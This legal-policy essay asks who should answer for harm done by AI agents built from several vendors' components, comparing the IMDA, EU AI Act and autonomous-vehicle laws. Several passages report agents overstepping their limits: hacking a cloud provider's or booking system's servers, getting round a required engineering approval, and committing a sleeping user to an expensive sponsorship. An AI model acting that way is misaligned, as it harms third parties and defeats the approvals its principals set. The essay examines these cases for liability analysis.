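# Naming one accountable operator for AI agents built from many vendors' parts

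## How an agent is assembled and why responsibility for it is spread out

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a task over several steps with little human involvement. While a chatbot produces text for a person to act on, an agent can search a database, send an email or move money by itself. Businesses use agents for customer service, programming, scheduling and shopping. The companies that sell agents often build only some of the parts. One firm trains the language model, another may adapt it, and others supply the software it acts through and the computers it runs on. If the agent does harm, it can be hard to tell whose part was at fault, and no single company is clearly responsible.

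One proposed remedy is to name in advance a single legal person, the accountable operator, who answers for the agent's conduct. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where a 2019 US model law makes one company, the "automated driving provider", the legal driver of the vehicle. How well it would work for agents depends on what an agent consists of and who holds each part.

### One refund, step by step

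For example, a company that sells a refund agent to small online shops may be an integrator, which combines other companies' parts into a working product. It rents a base model, the general-purpose AI model that plans and chooses the agent's actions, from a large AI developer. It buys a fine-tune, which is further training that adapts the base model to a task, from a specialist in retail customer service. It then connects a payment service and an email service as tools and runs the agent on rented cloud servers. The company is one of a thousand integrators that rent the same base model.

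A customer writes to a shop that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $60 back. The integrator's orchestration code, an ordinary program that coordinates the work, combines her email with standing instructions (look up the order, refund up to $100, ask the shopkeeper about anything higher) and sends them to the model. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes what happens next. The model provider, a business outside the agent, processes the request for a fee and returns text and instructions for the tools. The code passes these on, and the tools carry them out as far as their access rules allow. If a tool reports a false result, the coordinating code is responsible for rejecting it. The cycle then repeats. For the kettle, one pass finds the order, another triggers the payment and a last one sends the reply.

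The fine-tune has altered the model's internal numbers, so it affects every reply without appearing as a separate step in the logs.

Products put together like this are common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini, and only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Twenty of the 30 supported the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for plugging in outside tools. The index excludes agents built for a single trade, such as the refund agent, but 13 of its entries are platforms on which businesses automate this sort of work. At the other extreme, OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding code of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it, but even OpenAI has limited control over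 what happens when the agent uses an outside tool.

### What each supplier can see

In spring 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty members of the country's legal community to determine who is responsible for AI agents under private law. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sorts those involved into seven categories: model developers, tooling providers, platform providers, system providers, deployers, end users and affected third parties. These categories apply to the refund agent roughly as follows.

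| Layer | Who supplies it here | IMDA's category | What that supplier sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Large AI developer | Model developer | Its own training and safety tests; the requests it receives | What each shop needs; whether a refund was owed |
| Fine-tune | Retail specialist | None of its own | Its own training examples and tests | How the developer trained the base model; what happens in the shops |
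| Instructions and orchestration code | Integrator | System provider | Its code, and the messages passing through it | The inside of the model; errors in a shop's records |
| Tools | Payment and email companies | Tooling provider | Each call that reaches them | Why the agent made the call |
| Hosting | Cloud company | None of its own | Whether its machines are running | What the agent is supposed to do |
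| Deployment | The shop | Deployer | Its customers, orders and refund policy | Design flaws in the product it bought |
| Use | Shopkeeper or employee | End user | The instructions given and the actions put up for approval | Nearly everything upstream |

The customer with the broken kettle is an affected third party. She sees an email.

The refund agent has no platform provider because its integrator wrote the coordinating code. A shop that built its own agent on a platform such as HubSpot's Breeze would have one. In that case, according to Staufer and colleagues, the provider cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

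Two of the table's rows fit poorly into the Singapore scheme. IMDA's longer annex mentions fine-tuning only as something outside the model developer's control and has no entry for the company that does it. The group's worked example treats the cloud company as a third party and a victim, although the group noted that agents were actively using its systems. By contrast, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) lists hosting services and "model adapters" as separate roles. It also points out that a fine-tuner can work without knowing how the developer built the base model, while the developer need not know how others might fine-tune it or for what purpose. The Singapore scheme's omission of the fine-tuner is awkward for anyone choosing an accountable operator, since the agent's behaviour comes from the combined work of both companies.

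Nobody in the supply chain has full knowledge of the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses an agent may not know of the risks inside it. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks come only from the combination of parts, so they appear only once the agent is in use.

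The hardest case to deal with is one in which every part works as its maker intended and the agent still causes harm. Suppose two of a shop's customers share a name. A search of the order records returns both customers' records, as the search tool's author intended. The model has been fine-tuned to include the full record with each refund email, so it includes both. The email service delivers the message, which gives one customer the other's bank details.

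IMDA's group tested the law on a more dramatic, invented case. Alice tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything of high impact. Her details are in a document on a cloud service that is down for maintenance. The agent notes in its written reasoning that it ought to ask her, that she is asleep and that the class may fill up. It then hacks the cloud company's servers, which exposes other people's data to identity thieves. The browser tool worked correctly, clicking where the model told it to. The cloud company had industry-standard security, and Alice had added her own safeguard. The group accepted that the harm could have happened even if every company had taken reasonable care. A member of the group described a similar real case, in which an agent needed the head of engineering's approval to release a software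 fix, could not reach him, and found a way round the approval.

Wang and colleagues explain that under the component parts doctrine in US law, the supplier of a component is liable only if the component itself was defective, if its integration made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. The rule depends on the component still being recognisable inside the larger product. They argue that a fine-tuned model can't be separated into the original and the addition, so a court would have to trace what each company changed and how the change led to the harm, which would be slow and expensive. This seems right for the model and the fine-tune. Tracing a failure is less of a problem in the payment and email tools, because an expert can read their conventional code, provided someone pays for the work and the owner hands over the code.

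### Three duties in one word

Calling a company "accountable" for an agent can mean that it must answer to a regulator, compensate victims, or correct the fault. A company can have one of these duties without the others.

If the shop's agent sends out a customer's bank details, the data-protection authority will probably approach the shop. Reed and colleagues would keep such a business primarily responsible to its regulator, even though its suppliers have much of the relevant knowledge and control. The shop can explain itself, pay a fine and switch the agent off, but it cannot retrain the model.

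Under the European Union's AI Act, a company can be answerable to a regulator but not to a victim. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that authorities can fine a company and order it to correct its system or withdraw it from the market. The Act gives an injured person no right to sue, so she must rely on another law. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a refund agent may well not be one. Tool suppliers fall outside the Act's main roles, and the Act relies largely on contracts to cover them. A payment company may therefore have no duty under the Act to repair a faulty payment tool, even if no other firm can.

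An insurer is the clearest example of a party that only compensates. It pays the customer whose details leaked but does not change how the agent operates.

People disagree about who should answer for agents partly because they have different duties in mind. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* treats the coordinating code, as a stand-in for its designer, as the "clear focal point for ultimate responsibility". That points to the integrator, although the paper also holds that users who accept the terms take on responsibility for safe use, except for serious bugs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would make whoever controls each layer liable for it, and warns that recording a downstream company as the system's owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. Reed and colleagues object on similar grounds to placing all the responsibility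 on one party.

The objection is strong against a duty to correct, because naming the integrator doesn't give it access to the model's training. It is much weaker against a duty to compensate, because a company can pay a victim first and argue about fault with its suppliers later. IMDA's group considered such an arrangement, with one actor chosen for its finances or its closeness to the harm, but expected choosing that actor to be complex.

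### The legal vocabulary

The customer whose bank details leaked, and who has lost money to a thief as a result, can look to several bodies of law.

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and so causes that person a foreseeable kind of loss. The claimant must prove all of this, including which company was careless. Most of IMDA's group thought the common law, including negligence, could deal with many agent cases, but that claimants would struggle in practice with the technical evidence and the number of companies involved.

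Under strict liability, a person who causes harm pays for it, however careful that person was. Product liability applies this rule to defective products. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that in the United States an injured person may claim against anyone in the supply chain over a defect in design, manufacture or warnings, though courts sometimes judge designs by a test close to negligence. Services usually fall under negligence instead, and software has features of both a product and a service. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* records that EU lawmakers extended the definition of "product" to software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Singapore's product liability rules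 are much narrower and do not cover losses from AI.

When several companies are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victim claim the whole sum from any one of them. That company can then recover money from the others who contributed, a right called recourse. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, a business that has compensated an injured person has this right, subject to national law.

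Contracts determine much of how companies in an AI supply chain share losses. They can include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, often up to a cap. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that, on the taskforce's analysis, companies in the chain may divide risk and limit their liability as they see fit. The customer is not a party to those contracts and ordinarily cannot enforce them.

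Recourse and indemnities move money between companies but do not change the base model or its fine-tune. If the fault is in the base model, 999 other integrators are selling products with the same fault. The case for an accountable operator therefore depends on whether the named operator can get a fault corrected in a part it did not build, and whether an insurer can price that operator's risk when a thousand such operators may rely on one model.

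## How the automated driving provider works

The accountable operator is based on a model law, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). The commission is a US nonprofit whose members, all lawyers, draft legislation that states can choose to adopt. States control driving mostly by licensing drivers, setting rules for them and fining them. If nobody in the car is driving, the state has no one to license or fine, so the act uses the automated driving provider to fill that gap.

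The act applies to vehicles that can steer, brake and watch the road by themselves, at least some of the time, on roads open to the public. It excludes test vehicles, remotely driven vehicles, and driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, which still need a person to watch the road. The Uniform Law Commission's summary, *The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act (2019)*, places the boundary at level 3 on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering body SAE. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals for help.

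### From sworn declaration to number plate

Suppose an automaker wants to sell self-driving cars in a state that has adopted the act. It must meet one of three qualifications:

- it took a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that together do the driving;
- it filed a safety self-assessment of the system with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator;
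- it holds a registration with NHTSA as a manufacturer of motor vehicles or of equipment for them.

Only one of the three is needed, because the commission's official comment on the section requires "at least one". ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2021), a university centre's guide for that state, misreads the section by treating the first as compulsory and requiring one of the other two as well.

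The automaker then makes a declaration to the state's motor vehicle agency and pays a fee. It swears under penalty of perjury that it is qualified, that it can take on a provider's responsibilities, and that sufficient evidence shows each car's driving system can obey the rules of the road. It also appoints the agency to receive legal papers on its behalf, so that a person suing over one of the cars doesn't have to find the company's head office.

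The automaker may not have to hand over its evidence with the declaration. But if the agency investigates, the company must supply what the agency requests, prove what it swore and pay the cost. The agency can decline or rescind its recognition at any time, and the company has no vested right to keep it.

Once the agency recognises the provider, the provider designates its cars by notifying the agency. It is then the exclusive legal driver of each car whenever the automated system is driving. The commission compares this with the ordinary arrangement, in which a person obtains a licence and becomes a driver by driving. A company instead makes a declaration and becomes a driver by designating a vehicle that then drives itself.

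Becoming a provider is voluntary, so the act uses vehicle registration to give companies a reason to volunteer. Owners still register their cars, but the agency may register an automated vehicle only if a provider has designated it. Without registration, the owner can't use the car on public roads. The commission reasons that people are unlikely to buy a car they can't use, so an automaker that wants customers will have to volunteer.

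The provider may or may not own the car. In the commission's first example, an automaker sells cars to individual buyers, who own and register them, while the automaker remains the provider. In its second, a startup buys ordinary cars, converts them and uses them to run a ride service. The startup owns and registers the cars and is also their provider.

The commission suggests in its prefatory note that the volunteer might be one of many kinds of company, such as a component supplier, a data company, a fleet operator or even an insurer, provided it met the requirements.

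### Before and after a violation

Section 9 requires the provider to take reasonable steps to comply with the rules of the road while the system is driving, and makes the provider responsible for any violation that happens anyway.

The duty to take reasonable steps is forward-looking and covers how the company designs and runs its cars. The commission did not require perfect compliance because some traffic rules contradict each other and others don't match how people actually drive. Building a car that can cross a double yellow line or briefly exceed the speed limit for safety is therefore not a violation in itself.

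The provider is responsible for violations after they happen, even if it took reasonable care. If the car speeds, the provider should receive the ticket, just as a careful human driver would after a moment's inattention. Combining this responsibility with a duty to take reasonable steps seems sensible. If the law required only reasonable steps, the state would have to examine a company's engineering to enforce a speed limit, and if it only issued tickets, a large company could treat them as a running cost.

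The act also defines when the company is driving. Automated operation begins when the system takes over the whole driving task, and it ends only when a human driver or operator deliberately takes control. A system that freezes in the middle of a junction is still legally driving. The commission also considered what happens when a person grabs the wheel to avoid a crash that the system was about to cause. If the person acted reasonably, a court may treat the automated operation as continuing until the danger has passed or the crash has happened. A company could not easily escape responsibility by having its software hand over control a second before impact.

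### How the association ends

A car stays designated until the agency withdraws its recognition of the provider, the provider dissolves its business, or the provider gives notice that it is disassociating the car. The act sets no minimum notice period and does not require a reason, although an agency could require advance notice to itself and to the car's owner.

The owner bears the consequences when the designation ends, because the agency can then suspend or revoke the car's registration. The agency may grant a temporary registration for human driving only, or an ordinary one if the owner swears that the car can't currently drive itself and won't be used that way on public roads. Neither is much use if the car has no steering wheel, since a person can't drive it.

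A provider that withdraws still appears to be responsible for earlier violations, since its responsibility covers those that happened while the car was under its designation. The commission also notes that after an agency stops recognising a provider, the state may still treat it as the driver when enforcing traffic rules.

Modifying a car does not end its provider's designation. The commission knew that third parties might modify automated vehicles without the developer's involvement. An owner whose ordinary car is converted into an automated one needs a new registration, and therefore a willing provider. The act has no equivalent rule for altering the driving system of a car that already has a provider. Under a literal reading, the provider remains the driver until it finds out about the change and withdraws.

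Some states had dealt with modification in other ways by 2021. According to ATPRC, Florida protected the original manufacturer when a third party's conversion caused harm. Michigan made mechanics liable for modifying an automated vehicle without the manufacturer's consent, unless they followed the manufacturer's specifications.

### Why a company and not the computer

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, has long argued against calling the software the driver, even though it does the steering. He was the reporter for the commission's drafting committee, so his view is more the reasoning behind the act than an independent endorsement of it.

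Smith (2026) argues in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record of the Senate Committee* that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles are the ones operating them. In Smith's account, a company acts through "machine agents" (the driving system) and human agents, such as the remote staff who advise the cars and talk to passengers and the emergency services.

He gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put traffic signals out of action. Waymo's robotaxis sent the company's remote staff more requests for help at the dark junctions than they could handle, and the cars added to gridlock. Waymo had designed for the failure of individual signals but had not considered the effect of somewhat wider failures. The problem lay partly in the software and partly in the staffing, so a law that named the software as the driver would have covered only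 part of what went wrong.

Smith also thinks the best available proxy for a driving system's safety is whether the company behind it is trustworthy. Establishing safety directly takes millions of miles on real roads, and regulators need something to go on in the meantime. After a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian in 2023, the company shared video showing that a human driver had hit her first. It did not mention that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later paid a criminal fine over a false report. Inspecting the driving system would not have revealed the company's dishonesty.

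The main alternative is to treat the driving system as the driver, though in practice a company is still responsible for the driving. *H. F. No. 4521* (Sencer-Mura, 2026), a bill introduced in the Minnesota House of Representatives in March, counts the system as a licensed driver when no human driver is present. Because software can't pay a fine, the bill requires police to issue every citation to an "authorized operator", the person who holds the state's permit for the vehicle.

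Unlike the model act, the Minnesota wording counts all the vehicles under one authorisation as a single driver, so a fault that causes one violation in each of two hundred cars puts two hundred violations on one record. The model act leaves such record-keeping to the states, although the commission suggests that they might want to track and sanction providers as they do human drivers.

Smith's argument establishes that some company is driving, but it is less helpful in deciding which one. When a single firm develops the system and runs the service, that firm is the driver. If one firm writes the software, another builds the car and a third runs the fleet, all of them arguably develop or deploy the vehicle. The act deals with this by letting a qualified company volunteer to be treated as the driver, so nobody has to decide which company is really driving.

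### What the act leaves to other law

The provider answers to the state for how the car drives, but the act does not require it to compensate the person the car hits. Section 3 preserves remedies under other law, so a victim would sue for negligence or over a defective product, much as she would today. A court might give weight to the provider's status as legal driver, but the act does not require the provider to pay her first.

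The act also leaves insurance to existing state law. An automated vehicle must carry the same insurance the state requires of other vehicles, and an agency can refuse to register one without it. The act doesn't set a higher minimum or require the provider to buy the insurance. The commission lists insurance among the topics states may want to study further.

The more serious omission concerns repair. In its comment on section 6, the commission observes that continued safety is likely to need the ongoing involvement of "a technically competent entity" to handle data transfers, software updates and technical support. The commission is right, because a company that can pay fines but can't fix the driving system will keep being fined for the same fault.

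Yet the act does not directly test for this competence. The company swears that it is "capable of undertaking the responsibilities" of a provider, meaning the two in section 9. No provision requires it to show that it can change the driving system's software, or that it has a contract with somebody who can. Two of the three qualifications concern the company's past actions, and the third is a registration. On paper, a firm that makes brake lights could qualify as the driver of a car because it manufactures vehicle equipment, even if it had never seen the car's software.

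An agency would probably stop the brake-light firm, because it can investigate whether the company is capable, and the company has the burden of proof. The provider must also take reasonable steps to comply with the law. A provider that knows its cars run red lights and leaves them on the road is hardly doing that, so it would have to get the fault corrected or withdraw the cars. But both safeguards depend on the agency choosing to ask and knowing what to ask for. These agencies are the departments that issue number plates, and they may have little experience judging whether one company has enough access to another's software to repair it.

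The Minnesota bill is stricter on each of these points, at least for vehicles without a human driver:

- The permit holder, the vehicle's manufacturer, the driving system's manufacturer and any ride network are jointly and severally liable for a collision.
- The permit holder must have at least $10 million of cover for each occurrence.
- If the state suspends a permit over a dangerous driving decision, it must find that the system has improved enough to prevent a repeat before it restores the permit.

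The last of these requires repair before a return to the road, which the model act never explicitly does. But the bill is also less simple, because a victim may have four companies to sue, and those companies can argue with each other about who is liable.

### Who may drive a rented fleet

Soon after the commission published the act, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, objected to the qualifications. In *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, CEI welcomed most of the act but raised the case of companies that buy or lease self-driving cars they didn't help develop. Rental companies already work this way with ordinary cars, and many would like to continue when the cars can drive themselves. Because a rental company neither takes part in development nor manufactures the cars, CEI thought it would qualify only if NHTSA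 made rules to allow it. CEI concluded that the act "would effectively prohibit" the business.

CEI's claim about prohibition is wrong, and the best reply to it is in the commission's own comment on section 5. A fleet owner doesn't have to be the provider. If a rental company buys ten thousand cars from an automaker that has designated them, the automaker is the legal driver and the rental company registers the cars as their owner, as a private buyer would. The qualifications limit only who may be the legal driver.

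The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the rental company depends on the automaker's continuing consent. If the automaker disassociates the cars, ten thousand of them can no longer legally drive themselves on public roads. An automaker with its own ride service could decline to designate a competitor's cars at all. A prudent rental company would want a contract requiring the automaker to keep the designation for the life of the fleet, but nothing in the act would help it get one.

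CEI would have done better to argue that the qualifications are a poor way to find a company able to keep the driving system safe, if that is their purpose. A large fleet owner with its own engineers, detailed records of how its cars behave and a contractual right to software fixes might do the job well but could fail all three tests, while the brake-light manufacturer qualifies. Requiring a company to show that it can currently obtain repairs would admit the fleet owner and exclude the manufacturer.

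### Britain and Australia ask for more

The British and Australian schemes come closer to that requirement. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a minister authorises a vehicle to drive itself, and each authorisation must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. If no one in the car is responsible for taking over, the journey can also involve a second company, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator". Australia plans an "Automated Driving System Entity". The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles* describes its overall role, and the National Transport Commission's *Making sure the Automated Driving System is safe* lists what it will have to demonstrate.

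| | US model act: provider | UK: self-driving entity | UK: operator | Australia: planned entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a company gets the role | Sworn declaration, then notice designating its vehicles | Designation under the vehicle's authorisation | Licence | Certification |
| What it must show | One of three qualifications, and an oath that it is capable | Good repute, good financial standing, competence | Good repute, good financial standing, competence | Presence in Australia, finances, data recording and sharing, a safety management system, a protocol for police and emergency services |
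| What it answers for | Reasonable steps to obey traffic rules, and any violations | That the vehicle goes on driving safely and legally | Detecting and handling problems during a journey | Safety of the driving system for its whole life on the road |
| Public register | Not required | Required | Optional | Planned |

The British entity's main role is to take general responsibility for ensuring that an authorised vehicle continues to pass the "self-driving test" required for authorisation. To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel to an acceptably safe standard, and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, without anyone monitoring it. If the vehicle stops passing, commits a traffic infraction or fails to meet a condition of its authorisation, the minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the entity's agreement.

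*Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Transport, proposes that good financial standing for the entity with this responsibility should mean having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, including for cyber security. The entity would also need enough to respond to the regulator's demands and to pay penalties and redress orders. It might show this with a bank balance, an overdraft facility or insurance.

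A budget for updates forces a company to think about repair before it takes the role, but it doesn't give the company access to the code. The same document raises a problem with any duty to repair. An update changes the system the government approved, so officials asked at what point a software change should require a new authorisation.

The separate operator looks after the journey. The Department for Transport's examples include maintenance needs, trouble with passengers or loads, and emergencies that involve the police or the public. An operator may hire others to do maintenance, data management or even remote operations, but it keeps the ultimate legal responsibility for the journeys it oversees. A taxi or rental company, the kind of fleet owner that worried CEI, could hold an operator's licence while the developer of the driving system remained the self-driving entity, and each would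 be responsible for what it could control.

The drawback is that some failures involve both roles. In the San Francisco power cut, the cars' software handled dark traffic signals badly and the remote staff could not keep up. Under the British scheme, the self-driving entity would be responsible for the software and the operator for the response. If these were two companies, each could blame the other. One company may hold both roles, and the government says it wants an integrated scheme for companies that do, but the law does not require one company to hold both. Victims are better protected from such a dispute than regulators are, because a separate British law requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to pay victims first.

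Australia intends to make one corporation responsible for the driving system over its operational life. The National Transport Commission's *Keeping the Automated Driving System safe when it is on-road* describes a general safety duty supported by more detailed ones. Under the plan, only a certified entity, or someone acting on its behalf, will be allowed to fit a driving system to a car already in the country, so a workshop couldn't add a system that no company is responsible for. Certification will assess whether the company has the skills and capabilities to keep the system safe, whereas the American act accepts an oath unless the agency chooses to investigate.

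### Where the laws stand in late 2026

Very little of this system is in operation. In Britain, the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The UK government opened a consultation on a draft in June (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The law firm CMS says the consultation closes on 9 September and expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Britain is therefore unlikely to have its first authorised self-driving entity before next year.

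One part of the British act, the permit scheme for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. These permits are separate from the authorisation that names a self-driving entity. London's first robotaxi service did not use them. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars Wayve runs through Uber have ordinary private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver.

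Australia is further behind. Its laws do not allow automated vehicles on public roads outside trials, and the government is still developing the Automated Vehicle Safety Law. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) quotes a Tesla submission that gave 2029 as the expected start. Tesla was pressing for an earlier date, so it had a reason to stress the delay, but the law was still pending when the article appeared at the end of October.

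No U.S. state appears to have enacted the model act. States have instead written their own rules, with different definitions of an autonomous vehicle and different limits on what cities may do. ATPRC counted 38 states, plus the District of Columbia, with legislation or executive orders on autonomous vehicles by 2021. Robotaxis operate in several states under such laws, so their record provides almost no evidence of how well the automated driving provider would work.

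The lack of adoptions would also affect how the act works in any state that did adopt it. A provider recognised in one state counts as a provider in another only if both have substantially similar laws, so a car from a state without such a law has no automated driving provider in either state. The police would then have to rely on the older, broad definitions of a driver. The Uniform Law Commission thought that an occupant, the owner and the manufacturer might all face enforcement under those definitions.

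## Who could be named for an agent

The 2019 model act relies on a qualified company volunteering to be a car's legal driver, and vehicle registration gives companies a reason to volunteer. AI agents don't need such registration, so a law for them would have to choose the accountable operator directly or would need another way to get someone to volunteer. For the refund agent, the candidates are the developer of the base model, the fine-tuner, the integrator, the shop, the cloud host, the employee who uses the agent, and a new company formed to take on the role.

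A good candidate can change how the agent behaves, knows how the shop uses it, has enough money or insurance to pay for harm, and is easy for a victim to find. Finding the right company can be hard. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank brief produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that people do not always know they are dealing with an agent, so they may be unable to hold anyone responsible for it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a user in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. That person would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent, let alone to know who built it.

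### Seven candidates for one refund agent

| Candidate | Control over behaviour | Knowledge of the use | Ability to pay | Visibility to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can retrain the model for every integrator at once, but can't change a shop's instructions | Sees requests, but not whether a refund is owed | High | Low |
| Fine-tuner | Can redo its own training | Knows retail, but not this shop | Probably low | Almost none |
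| Integrator | Writes the instructions, picks the model and tools, and can stop the agent, but can't retrain the base model | Good, because the messages pass through its code | Uncertain | Low, unless the emails name it |
| Shop | Sets the refund limit and can stop using the agent | Best | Low | High |
| Cloud host | Can shut down the machines | Almost none | High | None |
| Employee | Approves refunds over $100 | Good for the cases she sees | Very low | Some |
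| New company | Whatever its contracts allow | Whatever others report to it | Depends on its capital and insurance | High, if a public register lists it |

Unlike the shop, the model developer has the money, and it can reach all thousand integrators with a single correction to the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that developers should deal with some risks, such as a model repeating sensitive material from its training data, because otherwise every integrator would have to build its own overlapping safeguard. But they note that a developer can't fully anticipate what will happen once somebody connects its model to a particular set of tools. The leak of one customer's bank details, for example, came partly from a search tool that the model developer may never have heard of.

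The shop and its customers know each other. The shop also sends the emails in its own name, which may matter in court. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users could check the answers. A customer might similarly argue that a refund email is the shop's own statement, whoever built the software. The ruling is only a partial guide, since Google also develops the AI behind its summaries. However, a small shop can't repair a model or pay for a large leak, and Interface says that downstream businesses often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have little bargaining power over contracts.

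The employee is a worse choice than the shop. Users are often easy to find, but they may not have controlled what happened. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The organisers pursued him because they could find him, although he had never approved the deal.

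The fine-tuner and the host are easier to rule out. The fine-tuner can change the agent's behaviour, but it is probably small, and the customer has no way of knowing it exists. The host can pay, but it can do little to the agent except turn off the computers. The payment and email companies are in a similar position, because each can refuse a request without knowing why the agent made it.

The integrator is the best single choice because it can see what the agent is doing and correct it. For example, it can add a check that blocks any email containing two customers' records, or rent a different model if the current one proves unreliable. It may have little money and be hard to identify, but a law can address both problems by requiring it to carry insurance and put its name at the foot of every email. A law can't as easily give a cloud company the integrator's knowledge of the agent's work,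 such as how refunds are handled. A newly formed company has a similar problem, since it can have plenty of capital and a public listing but starts with no control over the agent or knowledge of it.

"Integrator" is a job that different kinds of company do. A shop that builds its own refund agent on a platform is both integrator and deployer, while OpenAI is both integrator and model developer for ChatGPT Agent. A rule that named the integrator would therefore apply to both small shops and very large companies, so the law would need to set different financial requirements for them or let a small shop pass the role to the platform.

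### The name on the product

The EU's AI Act already makes the integrator the "provider" of an AI system in most cases. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A company that sells the refund agent under its own brand is therefore its provider. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, a separate role with its own duties, and the shop is a deployer. Authorities can usually identify the agent's provider by the brand, without having to work out who controls the agent.

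The role can pass to another company. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although contracts may allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
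- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a retail chain rewrites the refund agent's instructions so that it sorts job applications. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the chain becomes the provider and takes on duties such as risk management and record-keeping. Under Article 25(2), the integrator is no longer the provider of that system but must help the chain comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, an amendment adopted in June 2026 specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The integrator does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system.

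Article 25(3) covers AI that works as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The lift's manufacturer is the AI's provider if the AI comes onto the market with the lift under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name after the lift is on the market.

These rules put responsibility on the company that chose the new use, which is fair, since the integrator didn't offer the agent for sorting job applications. But the new provider usually knows less about the system than the original one. The retail chain has probably never seen the orchestration code, and if the integrator has ruled out high-risk uses, the chain must manage the risks without the integrator's help. The chain would do better to buy an agent from a company that sells it for recruitment.

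A company that sells a general-purpose agent can't avoid the provider's duties just by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials suggest that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

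A company that fine-tunes a model rarely becomes a provider. The refund agent isn't high-risk, so retraining its model does not trigger Article 25(1). Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model for a retailer takes a tiny fraction of that.

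The takeover rules will have little practical effect for some time, because EU lawmakers have delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the Act will make providers answerable to regulators, not to victims. Still, the brand test is a simple way to identify an operator, and a compensation law could use the same test.

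### One operator or two

Andrea Bertolini, a private law scholar at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, has proposed something close to an accountable operator for compensation claims. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a 2020 study for the European Parliament, he argued that the law should hold one party liable without proof of fault. That party should be the one best placed to identify, reduce and manage the risk, for example by buying insurance. Victims could then claim from a single company without a long argument about which part had failed. Bertolini would choose the party separately for each kind of technology, because the right one for a drone may not be right for a surgical robot. In a second study for the Parliament, in 2025, he recommended holding a single operator strictly liable for high-risk AI.

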